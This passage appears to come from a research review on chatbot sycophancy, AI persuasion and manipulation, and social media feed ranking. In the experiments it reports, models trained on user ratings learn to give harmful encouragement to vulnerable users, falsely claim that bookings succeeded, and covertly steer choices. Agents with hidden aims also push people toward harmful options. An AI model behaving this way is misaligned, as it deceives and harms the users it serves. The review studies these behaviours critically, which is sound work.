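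Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the problem is more fundamental because people have several layers of preferences. Someone may want to open an angry article now and also want to be a person who doesn't read such things. How people are asked what they prefer can also affect their answer. People favour a medical treatment more, for example, when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge how a person's values change, for example whether the person endorses the change on reflection and whether it rests on good evidence. They also require that the change be free from manipulation, so their approach still needs a definition of manipulation.

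### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled experiment testing whether language models would learn to manipulate users for better ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training whose behavior was almost entirely proper at first. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

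| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with a therapy chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
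| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users approve only of sound advice. The rest, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the others sound advice. It did not need to be told that these users were gullible.

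A simplified example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100 by giving each group what it approves of. Its average rating is then higher than if it gave everyone sound advice, even though the only difference is that it harms two users.

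Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

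Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests but didn't make them much safer in the therapy setting.

When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about intent.

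The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the researchers had written the instructions on what they would approve of. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to identify and exploit vulnerable users, but not how common such users are or how easily a model could identify them in real conversations. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, and they trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges because longer ones made training unstable. Since experiments with real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, they point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) that used human evaluators. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions, but the researchers did not test whether models target vulnerable people.

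### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

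The warning signs before release were weak. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

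OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the ratings are good.

As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users' ratings helped to train the model and existing tests missed the problem. A/B testing made the problem worse because it measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. But OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The change in GPT-4o was also broad enough for the company to notice within two days. If the model had flattered only one user in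 50, the problem would have been much harder to see in average ratings.

### How training can amplify agreement

A later theoretical paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), explains when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. It studies the common method in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to get higher rewards from that model. Under the standard formula linking choices to rewards, an answer that agrees with a user's false belief gets a reward 1 higher than an answer that corrects it if people choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

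Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief, r the extra reward for agreeing, and β the strength with which training pursues reward. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all corrections, then

share that agree after training = p × e^(βr) / (p × e^(βr) + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and r is 1, the share rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If the original model agrees 1% of the time, the same training raises the share to 3% and 7%, respectively. The training therefore affects a model much less if it confidently corrects the user from the start.

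When rewards vary from answer to answer, training can make the kind of answer with the higher average reward less common. Suppose all corrections earn 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, earn 3. Corrections earn more on average, and light training (β = 0.5) lowers the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 26%. But heavier training (β = 2) raises it to 71%, because the charming answers dominate. A developer who tested the model only after light training would wrongly expect heavier training to reduce agreement.

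Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the simplest example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at its original 30%. In their computational experiments, differences in reward between agreement and correction were common, and these differences changed models' behaviour in every configuration.

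The theory covers only agreement with false beliefs, not other behaviour that OpenAI reported, such as encouraging impulsive actions. Agreement can also be hard to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes answers that support a user's assumptions by leaving out counterevidence, without openly agreeing. A penalty for explicit agreement would miss these answers, and training could then favour them, much as filtering in the booking experiment replaced false claims with subtler steering.

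## What chatbots do to users' beliefs and choices

To study how flattery affects real people, researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that behave differently and have searched large numbers of real conversations for signs of harm. The experiments that trained chatbots to please simulated users could not measure these effects.

### Flattery and willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed something a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that clearly took a side. On ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39% of answers, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved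 badly in a dispute. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On a third set of questions, the models endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points.

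The human baseline has weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users may have the norms and biases of a particular group, although paid online workers gave similar judgements. The forum's 0% also results from the researchers choosing posts where the vote went against the writer. Some commenters may have disagreed with that vote, so the 51-point gap probably overstates the difference between a chatbot and a single human adviser.

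The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All of them then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism:

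| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

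People nonetheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Many participants also mistook agreement for impartiality and described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. Giving the reply a warm, human tone did not significantly change that effect either.

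The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery reducing people's willingness to apologise and how much from criticism increasing it. The researchers measured intentions immediately after one session, so it is also unclear whether the effect lasted or changed what people did.

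### Harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often conversations like these happen. The study looked for three kinds of what it calls disempowerment, in which a user might come to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

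A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or did afterwards, so the study mainly measured potential for harm. For example, a chatbot that writes every message in a user's romantic life could cause harm, but the user may be happy with the messages. The researchers counted harm as having occurred only if the user's own words in the same conversation pointed to it. Some users wrote that they had sent a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

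| | Severe potential for harm | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential for harm, so it is not a share of the column before it. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, since people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. But the transcripts do not show what users would have believed without Claude. Someone who already thought the neighbours were spying on them might have kept thinking so anyway.

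These percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Flattery was the most common source of false beliefs. Typically, users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they built on that answer. Claude rarely made things up outright.

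Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Users can rate a chatbot lower for harm they notice, but they usually don't notice when they have come to believe something false.

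Potential for harm became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who used Claude or who left ratings.

Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot they studied. Claude models also classified the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a person rated "severe" and Claude rated "moderate" counted as a match. Other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

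### Reliance and attachment

The same study looked for emotional dependence. Some users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Others treated it as a romantic partner, with anniversaries and a shared history, and were distressed by limits on conversation length. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

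These patterns do not show that Claude caused the dependence. Isolated people may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so could not follow anyone over time. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, but measured only whether participants said they would come back. To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent, researchers need to assign people to different kinds of use and follow them for weeks or months.

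### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

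The study found that how a developer refines a model after its initial training can matter more than the model's size. Training with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points to the shift in participants' opinions. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently. Giving a model personal information about the participant, such as age and party, added only about 0.4 points on average.

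Of eight persuasion strategies, providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it roughly as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

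The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers then compared chatbots with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

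The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. By the same measure, the best performers from an earlier online persuasion contest shifted it by 7.2 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The AI models averaged about 13 points, enough to move someone from 50 to 63 on the scale. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

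The models' advantage over human debaters seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies. The limits changed more than the number of claims, so this result alone doesn't show that claims made the difference, but claim counts also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best.

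Accuracy seemed to matter little to the people being persuaded. A persuader's total number of claims predicted their effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

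Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

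A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, though regular conversations might have a larger one. The participants had also agreed, for pay, to spend about 14 minutes discussing an issue in writing with a stranger. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

### Correcting and creating false beliefs

If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a chatbot could mislead people as easily as it corrects them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase such belief as well as reduce it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

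Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and the model then argued either for it or against it. In the first three experiments, a check of participants' chosen theories classified 91% as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
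| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

The safeguards on the standard GPT-4o made almost no difference, because the model complied with requests to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to be accurate reduced how much it misled people by about two-thirds and barely changed how well it corrected them. Even with that instruction, it raised belief in the theories by several points while making few plainly false claims. This fits Carroll and colleagues' argument that manipulation does not require lying.

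Truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments against a theory also made the social media posts participants drafted much more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect on the posts. But as with the flattering advice, participants gave higher ratings to the version that was worse for them, rating the chatbot that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that corrected them.

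After the misleading conversations, the researchers had a model correct its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Because the corrections came immediately, the experiments do not show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

Developers can also train models to refuse to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused. This protection depends on the developer, and someone who wanted to spread false beliefs could choose a different model.

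### Agents with hidden aims

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued openly for a position. A chatbot that claims to be helping with a decision may instead have an aim the user does not know about. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who considered imaginary problems such as what to buy or how to handle a personal conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product far beyond the person's needs or a response based on self-blame.

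One agent tried to help, while another had secret instructions to steer the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of hidden aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option:

| | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

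The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim greatly increased harmful choices, and the list of techniques did not increase them further. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial problems, only 13% of those who talked to the agent with just a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about this directly.

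People may be more careful when their own money or relationships are at risk. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people might have been easier to steer. The researchers measured choices only during the session.

### A developer's test of its own model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The studies covered decisions about public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had been secretly instructed to promote one option by manipulative means, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that was also secretly promoting an option but had been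 told not to deceive them. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

The studies measured actions as well as beliefs. For example, participants could sign a petition, or spend part of their bonus on an investment or a trial of a supplement. The petitions and products were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and increased petition signing more than the cards did. On investments, both changed beliefs and led more people to risk their bonus money. On supplements, the version told to manipulate persuaded more people to reverse their preference, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version significantly increased spending on supplements. Responses in India generally differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country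 may not predict results elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two versions were about equally effective. Like the result from Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that counting only manipulative phrases could miss much of a model's influence. However, the measure of effectiveness also includes changes of mind caused by reasonable arguments. The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to biased reading material, not how far people moved from the view they would have formed with balanced information.

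### Warning users during a conversation

Live warnings may protect people from some of this influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, explains how they work and names the hidden incentives they may serve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, and those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less than those who did not. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people they were talking to an AI did not protect them from flattery, so it may matter that these warnings explained what the agent was doing. But every participant in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment could not show whether such warnings would also make people reject honest advice.

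## What experiments on social media feeds have found

The chatbot experiments mostly measured the effect of a single conversation. A social media feed can influence people several times a day for years, so researchers have run large field experiments on whether the order of posts changes political attitudes. Some found no effect, and others found small effects. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things and studied people with different histories on the platform.

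### Ranking by predicted engagement

Most large platforms order posts mainly by predicted engagement, which means observed use such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. When a user opens the app, the system collects candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to react to each one, and combines the predictions into a score. A simple version is

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

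Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An insulting post about a politician has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and appears first, even if most of the replies are complaints. The company chooses the weights, and the score does not depend on whether the user was glad to see the post.

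*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that sensational, moralising and hostile posts tend to get more engagement. Critics therefore suspect that ranking posts by engagement makes politics more hostile. The simplest test is to replace this ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

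Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with university researchers. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. According to *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Stanford Graduate School of Business), nearly 200,000 volunteers took part and received five surveys between August and December.

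*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected this to reduce both polarisation on political issues and affective polarisation, which is usually measured as the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

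The chronological feed changed what people saw. The table gives figures for Facebook from NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023):

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Relative change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

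Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the usual ranking. They spent 37% more time per day than the average US user, compared with 73% more for those with the usual ranking. Yet the researchers found no significant change in either kind of polarisation, in political knowledge or in other key attitudes.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group. The study involved 23,000 users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Removing the posts cut the political news participants saw by more than half and lowered their knowledge of the news, but did not detectably change their political attitudes. Another experiment showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and also had no measurable effect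 on attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on outcomes such as polarisation or turnout.

The experiments found no detectable effect, but a small one could still exist. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect over many years, or people may get too much of their information elsewhere.

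### Emergency changes during the study

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook was not using its usual ranking during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

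*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes some of the changes, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Another, which Meta withdrew on 30 November, demoted posts with keywords linked to claims of election fraud. The memo covers only 12 of the 63 changes, and the full list is not public.

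Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one without them, since 0.59 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes were not in effect for the whole three months.

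The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the result on attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. If the ordinary ranking is more divisive, the experiment could have underestimated the effect of replacing it. According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their results and said they had urged caution in interpreting them. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

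### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who already used ranked feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed that reorders posts and adds some from other accounts, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

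Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The table shows how each group answered at the end:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
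| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on produced a statistically significant change in every row of the table, while turning it off produced none. Turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of opinions about policy and current events. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was turned on or off. The political effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

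To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts differed by 1 percentage point. News organisations' share of posts was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share was 21.5% and 27.3%, respectively. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

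The direction of the shift may therefore be weak evidence about ranking in general. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that engagement ranking amplifies whichever political content is already drawing attention. In another country or year, that content could lean the other way. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects could also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

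### Why turning it off had no effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. For example, a user might follow a political activist she had never heard of after the algorithm shows her one of the activist's posts. If she later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will appear there too, because switching off the algorithm doesn't undo her follows.

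People who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed at the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

This is probably only part of the explanation. By the researchers' measure, only about one participant in ten followed any conservative account, so these follows can directly explain lasting changes in only a minority. People may also keep an opinion after the posts that prompted it are gone, although most of the opinion change in the long-term chatbot study had faded by the follow-up. Participants had also originally chosen their own feed settings. The results held when the researchers adjusted for differences such as age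 and education, but people who avoid the default may have other traits, such as a wish for control, that make them react differently.

Whatever the cause, the result shows that the two kinds of experiment answer different questions. Let Y(past, present) be a user's average opinion given past and present feed settings. Then

effect of switching on = Y(off, on) − Y(off, off)

effect of switching off = Y(on, off) − Y(on, on)

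On X, switching the algorithmic feed on increased the share of users with negative views of Ukraine's president by about 7 percentage points, while switching it off reduced that share by less than 1 point. If only the current setting mattered, the two effects would be equal in size and opposite in direction. Past settings therefore seem to matter too, contrary to what the basic theory of performative prediction assumes.

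The Meta experiments measured only the effect of switching off ranking for three months. They are good evidence that a chronological feed would not quickly reduce polarisation among existing users, but they cannot show whether years of ranked feeds had already influenced those users. Even the X experiment did not compare people who had always been exposed to ranking with people who never had. Some of its chronological users may have tried the algorithmic feed before, and all of them read posts by people who compete for attention in that feed.

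Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

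### Changing which posts come first

A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, so opposing effects might have cancelled out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues tested a more specific change. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. According to Stray and colleagues, ranking such posts lower for ten days reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards a party.

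Stray and colleagues then tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They chose two themselves and the other three through a competition. Their browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts on each page and sent them to a server, which reordered, removed or added posts. Posts bound for the control group's feeds went through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged. Several of the rankings favoured "bridging" content, which is meant to appeal across political divides.

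| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
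| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations among the 9,386 participants. One component, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, shrank by 1.5 points. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose slightly, while empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

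Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not producing as much use as possible. The researchers conclude that a platform does not necessarily face a trade-off between its business and the public good. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences. An index covering things such as meaningful connections and upsetting content fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

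The evidence that the rankings reduced polarisation is fairly weak. The result was significant only at the 5% level, and the researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. All five estimates for polarisation point the same way, but they share a control group, so an unusually polarised control group would have made every ranking appear to reduce polarisation.

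Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for the week required to be included, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in all the groups, which makes it less likely to explain the differences between them. But the participants all used social media on a computer and were willing to keep the extension, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

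### How much a small effect matters

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. Stray and colleagues compare the change more favourably with the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which has been about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. A fall of 1.5 points would undo two and a half years of that increase. Both comparisons are correct, because the yearly rise is also small compared with the differences between people.

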